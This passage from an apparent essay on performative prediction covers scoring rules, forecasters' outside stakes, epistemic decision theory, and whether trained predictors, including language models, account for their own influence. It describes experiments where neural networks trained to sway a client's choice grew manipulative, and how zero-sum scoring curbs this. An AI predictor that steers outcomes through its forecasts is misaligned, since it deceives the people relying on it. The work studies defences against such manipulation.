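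In Hudson's scheme, the client hires at least two forecasters and pays each its own score minus the average score of the others. The client judges each project by its most favourable forecast and picks the one that looks best. Suppose there are two forecasters and one is honest. If the other reports 0.2 for the better project, the honest forecast of 0.5 still gets that project chosen, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.09. Overstating the worse project at 0.6 gets it chosen, but the dishonest forecaster then expects to lose about 0.12. If both forecasters report 0.2 for the better project, either can expect to gain 0.09 by switching to 0.5. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee such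 a result.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true chances for every action. Forecasts for actions the client does not take have no effect on payment, so forecasters have no incentive to make them exact. Hudson describes a decision rule that creates this incentive by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, but slight noise in the reports would make the client's choice nearly random. Averaging the forecasts is less sensitive to noise, but its guarantee covers only two forecasters, because with three or more a single honest report may not change the average enough to change the decision.

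Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the client's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, they became very accurate about the actions the client chose. But their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the client's results kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned.

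In one version of the training, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself. Another version tested what happens when forecasters disagree, by randomly switching off parts of one network to produce two different forecasts. This is a mild test, since both forecasts came from the same training history, whereas two rival firms might have quite different evidence.

Freezing the copy matters because two copies that always give the same report also get the same score, so the difference between their scores is zero whatever they report. They would then have no incentive to steer the client, but also none to be accurate.

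## How stakes outside the score change the forecast

Many forecasters care about an event for reasons unrelated to their score. The person forecasting the bond measure might own a paving company that would get work if it passes. The outside stake, m, is how much this forecaster values the measure passing, in points of the score. A stake of 1 equals the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores.

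If the forecaster cannot affect the vote, the stake is an outcome-only term, like the five-point bonus for a pass, and the contractor still reports 0.6. Chen, Gao and colleagues make the same point about prediction markets in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*: a risk-neutral trader who merely prefers one outcome trades as if they had no preference. This reasoning assumes that a point of score is worth the same to the forecaster whether the measure passes or fails, but an outside stake can make that false.

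### When a point is worth more in one outcome

Suppose a point is worth v₁ to the forecaster if the measure passes and v₀ if it fails. Under any smooth strictly proper rule, the best report then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀

The forecaster reports the odds they believe multiplied by the relative value of a point. This is why the forecaster who believed 0.5 reported 0.6 when dollars would buy more yen after a pass.

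A risk-averse person values an extra dollar less when they are already well off. If the client pays in dollars, the contractor therefore gets less out of a good score if the measure passes, and reports too low a chance of passing. By reporting low, the contractor hedges, giving up some pay in the outcome where they are already doing well in return for more pay in the other.

For example, suppose the client pays one unit of money plus the Brier score, and the forecaster values total income by its logarithm. With a belief of 0.6 and no stake, the best report is about 0.56, because the forecaster gains by hedging even the score alone. With a stake of 1, the best report is about 0.42, so the forecaster reports that the measure will probably fail despite believing that it will probably pass. An honest report would leave them with 1.84 after a pass and 0.64 after a failure, whereas reporting 0.42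 leaves them with about 1.67 and 0.82.

Jay Kadane and Robert Winkler drew attention to this problem in 1988, and economists now speak of a "no-stake condition" for honest reporting. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) worked out the effect of a stake under every proper rule for two outcomes. A risk-averse forecaster reports honestly only if an honest report gives them the same income in both outcomes. With the Brier score, this happens when their belief is p = (1 − m)/2, where m is their stake in the event. Reports are too low when the belief is above that value and too high when it is below.

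The researchers tested the theory in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, on 301 current or former university students. The participants considered 30 events, such as the sum of two ten-sided dice falling in a certain range. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments calculated from the Brier score. Because the dice fixed the true probabilities, the researchers could see how far the probability implied by each choice was from the true one. The highest payment for a forecast was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Two groups also received a bonus if the event occurred, of 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other.

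The bonuses lowered the reports, mainly for likely events. Without a bonus, the participants' fitted reports matched the true probability at 0.48. The smaller bonus moved this point to 0.425 and the larger one to 0.393. The theory predicts that the smaller bonus would move it to 0.25 and that the larger one would make every report too low. By the formula above, a match at 0.425 corresponds to a bonus of 600 francs, but the smaller bonus was 2,000. So people hedged in the predicted direction but much less than the theory predicts, perhaps because many of them did not add the bonus to the payments in the table.

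Other participants could also bet up to 2,000 francs on the event they were forecasting. In theory, such a bet can make the report independent of the forecaster's belief. If a winning bet gains k francs for each franc risked, the forecaster adjusts the bet until p·k·v₁ = (1 − p)·v₀. Substituting this into the formula for the best report gives r = 1/(1 + k), which doesn't depend on p and equals the price of a one-dollar contract at the same odds. So a risk-averse forecaster who can buy such a contract for 40 cents will report 0.4 over a range of beliefs, and the client learns only the market price. The participants' reports did become less sensitive to the true probability, but they were far from constant.

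### Payments for forecasters who dislike risk

One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Expected utility is linear in that chance, so risk aversion no longer matters. But Armantier and Treich point out that the outside stake would have to be in lottery tickets too. If the contractor's stake is in money, the prize is worth less to them after a pass, and the multiplier v₁/v₀ applies again.

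A client who knows how risk-averse the forecaster is can instead use the earlier fix and pay the amount of money whose utility equals the score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* applies this to exponential utility, −e^(−θz), where z is money and θ measures risk aversion. The client picks a positive concave curve and pays minus the logarithm of its tangent heights, divided by θ, instead of the usual tangent heights themselves.

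The paper proves that if the client does not know θ and wants one rule for every risk-averse forecaster of this kind, only two types of rule qualify, apart from some freedom in reports of exactly 0 or 1. In the first, the payment does not depend on the report. In the second, the forecaster receives a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it does not. From the second type, the client learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below one half.

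An outside stake distorts reports under both solutions. With exponential utility, a stake of m multiplies the value of a point after a pass by e^(−θm). If θ and m are both 1, a forecaster who believes 0.6 will report 0.36, even under a rule designed for their exact degree of risk aversion. Under the cruder rule, they will call a pass likelier only if they believe its chance is above 0.73. The client cannot tell a report of 0.36 from this forecaster apart from the same report by someone who believes 0.36 and has no stake. Armantier and Treich cite a general result of this kind by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra from 1995. It shows that when people's stakes are hidden, their beliefs cannot be measured without bias from their trade-offs between outcomes, even if the client knows their utility function.

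### Payments that arrive at different times

Impatience can also make a point worth more in one outcome than in the other. Suppose the client pays at once if the bond measure fails but waits for a legal review if it passes, and the forecaster values the delayed payment at 0.9 of its face value. A forecaster who thinks the measure has a 0.6 chance of passing then gives the score for passing a weight of 0.54 and the score for failing a weight of 0.4, and reports 0.54/0.94, or about 0.574. The delay lowers the report by more than two percentage points because it multiplies one column of the table by 0.9. Adding 100 points to every score in that column would have left the report at 0.6.

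Hoga and Lehmann (2026) argue in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that preferring earlier payment can change forecasts on a large class of ordinary questions. Suppose Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series, and a forecaster gives the chance that she will win it. She can win the series in the second match but can lose it only in the third, so a correct "yes" may pay early, while a correct "no" always pays late. If each match is a coin toss, her chance of winning is 0.75. A forecaster who values a payment after the second match 10% more than one after the third will report about 0.76. Questions about whether a war will start or a law will pass before some deadline have the same structure.

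The researchers looked for the effect on Metaculus, a forecasting site that awards reputation points soon after an outcome is known. They compared questions with a fixed settlement date, such as elections, with questions that could resolve early only as "yes". The main analysis compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts across the two types, adjusting for topic. Events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% when the date was fixed and 36.4% when the question could resolve early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% with a fixed date and 79% when early resolution was possible.

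Impatience alone is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. By the odds formula, forecasters would have to value points for "yes" about 17% more at the lower frequency and about 60% more at the higher one, even though half the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann respond to the suggestion that this is an ordinary bias by noting that the pattern reverses for questions that can resolve early only as "no". But those questions are often about whether something will last, so people who overestimate the chance of change would produce the same reversal.

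Their preferred remedy is to settle every forecast on a date fixed in advance, whatever happens before then. A client could also offset the delay by increasing later payments, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is.

### A stake combined with influence

If the forecaster does have influence, even a simple added stake changes the report. In the linear model, a misreport of d moves the chance of passing by a·d, which is worth m·a·d to the contractor. Adding this to the earlier gain from misreporting gives

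a(2p − 1 + m)·d − (1 − 2a)·d²

When a is below one half, the best report is therefore

r* = p + a(2p − 1 + m)/(2 − 4a)

with the same limits of 0 and 1 as before. With a base chance of 0.6 and an influence of 0.1, the results are:

| Outside stake (m) | Best report | Induced chance | Error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.595 | 0.045 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.011 |
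| 1 | 0.675 | 0.6075 | 0.0675 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

A forecaster with no stake and an influence of 0.3 also reports 0.675, so a client cannot tell from one report whether the forecaster has a stake in the vote or just a responsive audience.

If the report is honest, the forecaster is better off by 2p − 1 + m after a pass than after a failure. A risk-averse forecaster who can't influence the outcome shifts the report to narrow this gap. A risk-neutral forecaster who can influence the outcome shifts it in the opposite direction, to make the better outcome more likely. If a forecaster is risk-averse and also has influence, the two effects oppose each other and could cancel.

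The report at m = −0.2 is also honest only by coincidence. At a base chance of 0.6, the forecaster scores 0.2 points more after a pass than after a failure, which exactly offsets the stake of 0.2 against a pass. At a base chance of 0.7, the same stake leads to a report of 0.7125. To create this balance deliberately, a client would have to set the stake at 1 − 2p, which requires already knowing p. Basing the stake on the report instead, with a bonus of 1 − 2r for a pass, also fails, because the total is then −r² whatever happens and the forecaster reports 0. A proper rule rewards honesty only because the gap between the score for a pass and the score for a failure changes with the report, so a bonus that removes the gap at every report also removes the incentive to be honest.

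The client can make the stake less important relative to the score by paying more for the score. Multiplying the Brier score by c has the same effect on the best report as dividing the stake by c. For the contractor with a stake of 1, multiplying the score by 10 lowers the report from 0.675 to about 0.619, and multiplying it by 100 lowers the report to about 0.613. The report never falls below 0.6125, because the forecaster still gains from a more predictable vote. For an opponent of the measure with a stake of −1, increasing c raises the report from 0.55 towards 0.6125. The report reaches 0.6 at c = 5, and increasing c further makes it less accurate.

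Larger payments also give people more to hedge. When Armantier and Treich multiplied all the payments by ten, reports bunched much more closely around one half. At the point where reports matched the true probability, a one-point rise in that probability raised the report by 0.74 points with the original payments but only 0.29 points with the larger ones.

Paying the forecaster the difference between their score and that of an honest, well-informed rival instead removes the term 2p − 1 but leaves m, so the contractor reports 0.6625. Combining the two methods, by multiplying this difference by ten, lowers the report to about 0.606.

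### Deducting a known stake

A client who knows m can subtract it from the payment when the measure passes. The contractor then reports 0.6125, like any other forecaster with an influence of 0.1. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops this idea for cases where the forecast affects a decision but not the event. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high. In that case, the mayor will rent a banquet hall whose owner is related to the weather forecaster.

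Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast reaches 0.5, and the rental is worth 0.04 points to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.35 loses 0.0225 points under the Brier score by reporting 0.5, but gains 0.04 from the rental. Exaggerating gives a net gain for every belief between 0.3 and 0.5. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.2 reports it honestly, because reporting 0.5 would lose more points than the rental is worth. The incentive to lie is therefore concentrated near the threshold, unlike in the linear model, where every small change in the report changes the chance.

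Boutilier's compensation rule pays a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, since the mayor can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the chosen venue.

However, a forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would rather say nothing than give a forecast and have the benefit deducted. To ensure that forecasters take part whatever they expect, the payments may have to cover the largest difference in value, to the forecaster, between any two decisions. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests agree with the client's or are small compared with them.

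The mayor must also know the size of the benefit. If the mayor knows each benefit to within δ and always deducts, for example, the lowest possible value, the forecaster can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier score, a misreport of size d lowers the expected score by d², so the best report is within √δ of the truth. The method therefore needs high precision, since even knowing the benefit to within 0.01 points allows a misreport of 0.1. The harm to the mayor is smaller than this suggests, because a misreport matters only if it crosses the threshold, and near the threshold the two venues are almost equally good. Boutilier suggests a scoring rule whose penalties are steepest near the thresholds that matter most.

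He finds that when a market has several experts, the client generally has to subsidize each of them, so the cost grows with the number of experts. Shi and colleagues found much the same for forecasters who could sabotage the outcome.

### Markets whose traders have outside interests

Chen and colleagues keep the payment rule unchanged and ask what other traders can learn from a trader with a stake outside the score. In their main example, a government agency will use the final price in a prediction market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy, and a vaccine maker trades in that market. Each trader changes the market's probability and receives the logarithmic score of the new probability minus that of the old one. The vaccine maker trades first and another trader goes last.

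In one of their numerical examples, the maker's evidence implies a chance of a severe season of either 0.64 or 0.54, and its outside profit, in points, equals the final price. If the evidence supports 0.54, the maker loses about 0.021 points in the market by reporting 0.64. But if the second trader believes the report, the final price and the outside profit both rise by 0.1. The second trader therefore cannot assume that a report of 0.64 reflects the maker's evidence.

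The maker can still convey its evidence by giving up some of its score. By the paper's formula, a maker with the weaker evidence gains nothing by reporting about 0.75 or more, even if the second trader believes the report. A maker with the stronger evidence can report 0.75, giving up about 0.028 points, and the second trader will infer that it has the stronger evidence and set the final price correctly. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get a costly education that less able workers would not find worthwhile. Information is lost in some other equilibria, though the paper gives reasons to think these are less likely in many cases.

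All this holds only if both traders know that the stake exists and how large it is. If the second trader is unsure whether the maker has a stake, and the possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything. A maker with weak evidence and a stake can then report 0.64 and be mistaken for one with strong evidence and no stake.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the model. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market run by Robin Hanson and others, in which half the traders earned more if prices were high. These traders tried to raise the price, but it stayed about as accurate as before because the other traders expected this and were willing to trade at lower prices. Outside the laboratory, a party emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin state election to encourage them to buy its contracts in an election market, hoping to sway voters, and the price moved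 for a while.

### Telling a stake in the event from a stake in the score

The party wanted votes, and would have wanted them even if the market had paid nothing. A forecaster who cares only about the score doesn't want votes for their own sake, but both may push events in the same direction. Comparing their forecasts at different base chances can tell them apart. In the linear model with an influence below one half, a forecaster who cares only about the Brier score overstates the chance of a pass when the base chance is above 0.5 and understates it when the base chance is below 0.5. A stake moves this turning point to (1 − m)/2, the same belief at which a risk-averse forecaster is honest. If m is greater than 1, the forecaster overstates the chance of a pass at every base chance below 1. A client would need a good independent estimate of p to detect the stake this way, and could never detect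 it from the reports of a forecaster without influence.

The client could also pay a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy. The forecaster who cared only about the score would then have no reason to steer the vote, but the contractor would have no reason to hold back and would report 1. Adding an audit to the flat fee, as Chan proposes, would only partly restrain the contractor. With an expected penalty of (r − p)² and an influence of 0.1, a stake of 1 leads to a report of 0.65. A forecaster with a stake may also act on it in other ways, as Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) note of employees who trade in markets about their own work.

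If a forecaster still has a stake after a flat fee replaces her score, that stake may come from a different score. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied this case in 2010, using two prediction markets on related events. Alice trades in the first market. Bob then trades in the second, using what he inferred from her trade, and Alice trades there after him. She can profit in the second market by misleading Bob and then correcting his mistake, so she has a reason to distort the first price even though both markets reward accuracy. She would have this reason even if the first market paid no rewards, as long as the second stayed open.

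## Whether accuracy should count what a belief brings about

Every forecaster with influence discussed so far has considered the effect of a report when choosing it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational believer should likewise consider the effects of holding a belief. The dispute is part of epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to beliefs and uses accuracy as the utility. In this theory, beliefs come in degrees called credences, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A scoring rule such as Brier's measures how far a person's credences are from the truth in each possible world. The theory therefore ranks pairs of belief and world, much as a forecaster's score ranks pairs of report and outcome.

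Philosophers use the theory to explain why rational people follow certain rules. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the bond measure will pass and 0.6 that it will fail. The squared errors add up to 0.52 whether it passes or fails. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they would add up to 0.50 either way, so those credences are closer to the truth. In 1998 James Joyce proved, for a range of accuracy measures, that any credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than some alternative whatever happens. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that the most accurate plan, on average, for handling new evidence is to conditionalize, which means adopting the credences one already had on the supposition that the evidence was true. Like McCarthy's theory of the weatherman, these arguments assume that a belief has no effect on what it is about.

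### Greaves's cases

Greaves dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In the case she calls Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers staff who lack confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x. In the linear model of the bond vote, Bob's influence would be 1, and Alice's would be −1 with a base chance of 0.5.

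The hardest case is the Garden of Epistemic Imps. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Each therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will certainly come out if she is certain that no child is there.

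Suppose Emily lowers her credence in the visible child from 1 to 1 − d, and matches her other ten credences to the chances. Her expected total of squared misses is then

d² + 10 × (1 − d²)/4 = 2.5 − 1.5d²

The first term is her error about the visible child, and the second is the unpredictability of the other ten. Her expected loss is 2.5 if she honestly gives the visible child a credence of 1, but only 1 if she gives it a credence of 0, because complete denial adds one point of error about that child and removes all the uncertainty about the other ten. With four children in the summerhouse the two losses would be equal, and with fewer, honesty would have the lower loss. The logarithmic score penalizes complete denial without limit, but honesty still doesn't minimize expected loss. With ten children in the summerhouse, a credence of about 0.06 in the visible child has an expected loss of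 about 4.2, against 6.9 for the honest credence of 1.

Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Taking it seems irrational, since Emily has conclusive evidence of the child in front of her.

### Evidential, causal and deliberational versions

Decision theorists have several ways to handle choices that are connected with the state of the world, and Greaves considered the epistemic version of each. Evidential theorists rate a credence by its expected accuracy, given that the person adopts it. Causal theorists count only what adopting the credence would bring about. The two methods agree about Emily, Bob and Alice, because in each case the belief causes the change. On both methods, Emily should deny that the child is there, Bob should be certain of success or certain of failure, and Alice should settle on 0.5.

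The methods disagree when a belief is evidence about an outcome but doesn't affect it. Suppose a campaign consultant scanned the bond forecaster's brain yesterday, predicted today's forecast, and spent money accordingly. The measure's chance of passing is 0.3 times the predicted forecast plus 0.42, the same formula as for a forecaster with an influence of 0.3 and a base chance of 0.6. An evidential forecaster still reports 0.675, because that report is associated with the highest expected score. A causal forecaster reasons that the money is already spent, so the report can't change the chance and should match it.

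But the causal forecaster's opinion of the chance depends on what they expect to report. If they are inclined to report 0.675, they infer a chance of 0.6225 and would rather report that. If they are inclined to report 0.6225, they infer a chance of about 0.607, and so on down to 0.6, where the revisions stop. Deliberational theorists make this process part of the theory. They require a choice to look best even to someone who has taken into account that they are about to make it. Decision theorists call such a choice ratifiable.

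Deliberation doesn't help Emily, because she already knows how the children will respond to each credence and learns nothing new about that by noticing which one she is inclined to adopt. All three methods therefore favour the bribe. Greaves concluded that there may be a basic mismatch between the ordinary idea of rational belief and any theory that judges beliefs by the accuracy they produce.

### The argument from direction of fit

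Konek and Levinstein (2019), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, try to keep accuracy as the basic value while condemning the bribe. Their argument has four premises:

1. A belief is good to the extent that it fits the world. It earns no credit for making the world fit it.
2. The value of a set of credences in a possible world is therefore its accuracy in that world, with nothing added for having helped to bring that world about.
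3. People should rank sets of credences by their best estimate of this value, based on how they take the world to be.
4. A person is epistemically irrational if they rank some other credences above their own, or should do so given their evidence.

The first premise comes from an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct the list. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. Konek and Levinstein add that if God believes there is light before there is any, the belief has no epistemic value yet, even if it is about to cause light.

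Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that there is a child on the grass, and she knows that the other ten are coming. Credences of 1 for all eleven children would be perfectly accurate, while hers are wrong about the child on the grass. She should therefore rank those credences above her own, so she is irrational to keep her own. Yet if she switched, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5. Konek and Levinstein accept this result because they use their ranking to identify defective states of belief, not to tell people what to do. They also accept that someone who cared only about accuracy should take the bribe if she could. They compare this with having practical reasons to believe that a partner is faithful, despite evidence of an affair.

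The table compares the verdicts. The last row covers the harsher version of Promotion, in which the boss promotes Alice if and only if her credence is below one half.

| Case | Chance if the credence is x | Best credence, counting its effect | Credences that pass the fourth premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | 1 for the visible child, 1 − 0.5x for each of the others | 0 in the visible child | 1 in the visible child |
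| Harsher promotion | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

### Objections to the premises

Selim Berker agrees that beliefs earn no credit for their effects, but he denies that epistemic norms rest on the value of accuracy or of anything else. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013), he argues that basing norms on value leads to implausible trade-offs between beliefs, of which Emily's bribe is an extreme example. He extends the argument in *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (also 2013), where he describes epistemic norms as backward-looking or "sideways-looking", meaning that a justified belief responds to evidence or fits with other beliefs. One of his examples is a patient who will recover if she believes she will, although 80% of people with the illness do not recover. Intuitively, she is not required to believe she will recover. Konek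 and Levinstein can agree, because if full belief ensures recovery and the chance is otherwise 0.2, credences of 1 and 0.2 both pass their test.

A more recent objection to the first premise concerns desires. Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, imagines someone packing numbered boxes with presents, the first of which visibly contains mud. If you want the mud, the packer will put the good presents in the even-numbered boxes, and you will then be able to want the right ones. Wanting the mud seems as misguided as Emily's denial. But desires have the opposite direction of fit from beliefs, so Roth thinks Konek and Levinstein must approve of this bribe. That doesn't quite follow, because they judge an action by how well it satisfies a person's desires and offer no test for the desires themselves. Still, Roth's example shows that direction of fit can't fully explain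 why such bribes seem wrong.

Greaves raises a technical objection to the second premise. Holding the world fixed means using Savage's formula, which weights each state by its present probability, and the result depends on how one divides the states. For the bond vote, the formula leaves out the forecaster's influence if the states are "passes" and "fails", but includes it if the states specify how the vote would go after each report. Konek and Levinstein answer that accuracy depends on the truth of every proposition a person has a view on, so the right states are the most finely described possible worlds. But those worlds also specify what the person believes, so the formula has to score credences in worlds where the person doesn't hold them.

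Carr (2017), in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, thinks this makes the formula hard to interpret. In her version of Leap, your yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your credence is now 0.5. With the world held fixed, a credence of 1 has an expected Brier loss of 0.5, and staying at 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. But you know that if you became certain of success, you would succeed and your loss would be zero. If you know a quantity's value, your expectation of it should equal that value. Carr therefore concludes that the formula measures the fit between a world and a credence function considered as an abstract mathematical object, whether or not anyone holds it, rather than how accurate your credence would be.

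Carr still prefers this formula to one that counts effects. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems at least permissible, and it would be odd if the evidence supported both 0 and 1 but nothing in between. But she objects that philosophers have justified the formula by saying that belief aims at accuracy, even though the formula can favour credences that one knows to be less accurate than others one could have had.

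Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy about presents. You could make sure that your partner's present matches her desires by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them. Or you could find out what she already wants, which will probably produce a worse match but is the right way to choose a present. The analogy makes their preference easy to understand, but accepting it means accepting much of Carr's point, because if the match has to come about in the right way, accuracy alone does not explain why Emily should refuse the bribe.

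The third premise has to be repaired before it counts against Emily. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to be the most accurate. If Emily denies that the child is there and judges by her own credences, she expects no loss and passes the test. Konek and Levinstein therefore require people who know the chances to estimate accuracy from the chances and not from their own credences. They acknowledge that this requirement is not fully general, because people could be rewarded for holding false beliefs about the chances themselves. Emily's fault then seems to be that she ignores her evidence, much as Berker would say, and her accuracy score only reflects the result.

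### When no credence passes, or too many do

Michael Caie, another critic of standard epistemic utility theory, prefers to count a belief's effects when measuring its accuracy. Carr illustrates his view with a handstand that succeeds exactly when your credence in success is 0.5 or less. If your credence is 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, you succeed and your total loss is 0.25. With the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5, you also succeed, but your loss is 0.5. Caie concludes that it can be rational to have credences that break the laws of probability, which is the opposite of what Joyce's argument was meant to show.

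By the fourth premise, nobody in this position is rational, because someone whose credence in success is 0.5 or below should prefer a credence of 1, and someone whose credence is above 0.5 should prefer 0. The stylized epidemic in which no forecast was accurate had the same structure. Konek and Levinstein accept this verdict and point out that ordinary choices can raise the same problem. In their example, each of two buttons pays more if the person prefers the other, so the person knows that whichever button they prefer is the worse one.

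The premise can also be too permissive. In Leap it allows Bob to go from 0.5 to certainty without any new evidence, so it doesn't explain why people should conditionalize. Joyce had earlier suggested judging the act of adopting a credence separately from the resulting state. He compared this to a pill that makes people take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can recommend the pill and still call the later choice irrational. Carr replies that this works only when the resulting state has something wrong with it. There is nothing wrong with being certain of a handstand that you will certainly do, so any fault lies in how you became certain.

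She also describes a case in which any credence moves the chance half a point away from itself, except for 0.79, which produces a chance of exactly 0.79. She uses the case against a proposal to score credences by their distance from the chances, but it applies here too, since only 0.79 satisfies the fourth premise. It does so only because it is a fixed point, and it is hard to see how the evidence could support that number in particular.

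Roth's other objection uses a sentence that becomes false when you believe it. Suppose all the evidence shows that your friend Artie is the murderer, but you can't bring yourself to believe it. The sentence "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it" is then true and well supported. Roth argues that holding the world fixed leads to the absurd conclusion that you should believe this sentence. The objection works if people should adopt whatever credences they now rank highest. But Konek and Levinstein only ask whether credences would pass their test once adopted, and belief in this sentence would fail it. Their account lets you believe that Artie did it, notice that you believe it, and reject the sentence.

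### Later positions

In 2018, Richard Pettigrew accepted that one should take the bribe. He attributed the contrary intuition to a rule of thumb by which people approve of beliefs that their evidence supports. Following this rule usually leads to accuracy, but not in cases like Emily's. Roth replies that if people were following this rule, believing the sentence about Artie should seem fine to them, but it doesn't.

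In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that philosophers have conflated two projects under the name of epistemic decision theory, and that the norm they call Propriety cannot hold in one of them. In Carr's handstand example, a person with a credence of 0.5 knows that a credence of 0 or 1 would turn out more accurate. Counting a belief's effects can therefore undermine the principle that a person with coherent credences expects those credences to be the most accurate.

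Roth's own proposal lies between the two sides. He holds that you should believe whatever it would be best to believe, given what would be true if you believed it. But he adds that causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better. So Emily must refuse the bribe, because it would improve only her beliefs about other children. Bob is allowed to be certain of success or certain of failure.

This would not necessarily stop the bond forecaster from exaggerating, because a forecast of the vote affects the vote itself. A forecaster with an influence of 0.3 should still report 0.675 if "best" means having the highest expected Brier score, but 0.6 if it means matching the chance that the evidence supports once the report is out. In the handout, Roth allows beliefs to be good or bad in several ways, including truth and evidential support, and does not choose between these two meanings of "best".

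### Two ways to maximize the same score

The philosophers' disagreement corresponds to two readings of "maximize the score". On the first, the forecaster looks for the report that scores highest once its effect is counted, which is called the performatively optimal report. On the second, the forecaster looks for a report that no alternative would beat, given the chances that the original report induces. Konek and Levinstein's test selects this second kind, called a performatively stable report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their supplement that under any strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

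The difference between optimal and stable reports can be expressed as a game in which one player chooses a report and another chooses a probability for the event. The first player is scored on how well the report matches the second player's probability, and the second on how well that probability matches the chance induced by the report. If both choose at the same time, each takes the other's choice as given, and the equilibria are the stable reports. If the first player moves first and anticipates the response, the best move is the optimal report. Oesterheld and colleagues link evidential decision theory to optimal reports. They link causal and deliberational decision theory to stable ones, but only for an agent who believes that the report is connected with the chance without causing it. A causal decision theorist who knows that readers will respond to the forecast also chooses the optimal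 report.

Two forecasters can therefore have the same score function, influence and knowledge of their readers, yet only one of them will steer the outcome. With a base chance of 0.6 and an influence of 0.7, a forecaster who counts the report's effect on the outcome reports 1, which raises the bond measure's chance of passing to 0.88. A forecaster who treats the chance as fixed reports 0.6, which leaves it at 0.6.

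The difference also determines whether a term that depends only on the outcome changes the report. Forecasters with an influence of 0.1 who count their effect report 0.6125 under the plain Brier score, 0.925 with a five-point bonus for a pass, and 0.3 with a five-point bonus for a failure. Forecasters who hold the chances fixed report 0.6 under all three schemes, because the bonus adds the same expected amount whatever they report, as it does for a forecaster with no influence.

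A forecaster that holds the chances fixed when evaluating its forecasts has no motive to steer events, but its forecasts can still influence them. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all stable, and such a forecaster has no reason to prefer one to another. Suppose the newspaper starts with a guess and keeps revising it to match the chance of failure that the guess would induce. It will end up at 0.1 if it starts from 0.55, but at 0.9 if it starts from 0.65, in which case the bank will probably fail.

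## Whether trained predictors take their own influence into account

A trained predictor may account for the effect of its own report on the outcome, or it may treat the outcome's probability as fixed. Which it does depends on how developers train it, what data they use, and what it learns beyond the behaviour that training checks, because developers do not program this directly.

### Pretraining on finished text

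Developers first train a large language model to predict text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. For example, if an old news story says that a bond measure passed, and the model gave "passed" a probability of 0.6, it scores −0.51 for that word. The training software then adjusts the model slightly in the direction that would have raised the score.

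The journalist had already written the story, so assigning a higher probability to "passed" cannot change how the vote went. The prediction has no influence on the outcome, so the classical theory applies.

One prediction also cannot make a later one easier during pretraining, because at every step the model is given the author's actual words, not its own earlier predictions. Suppose half the sentences of a certain kind continue with word A, after which the next word is obvious, and half with word B, after which it is hard to predict. The text contains A half the time whatever the model predicts, so giving A a probability of 0.7 lowers the expected score for that word by about 0.09 and improves no later score. The pseudonymous writer porby makes this argument in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023).

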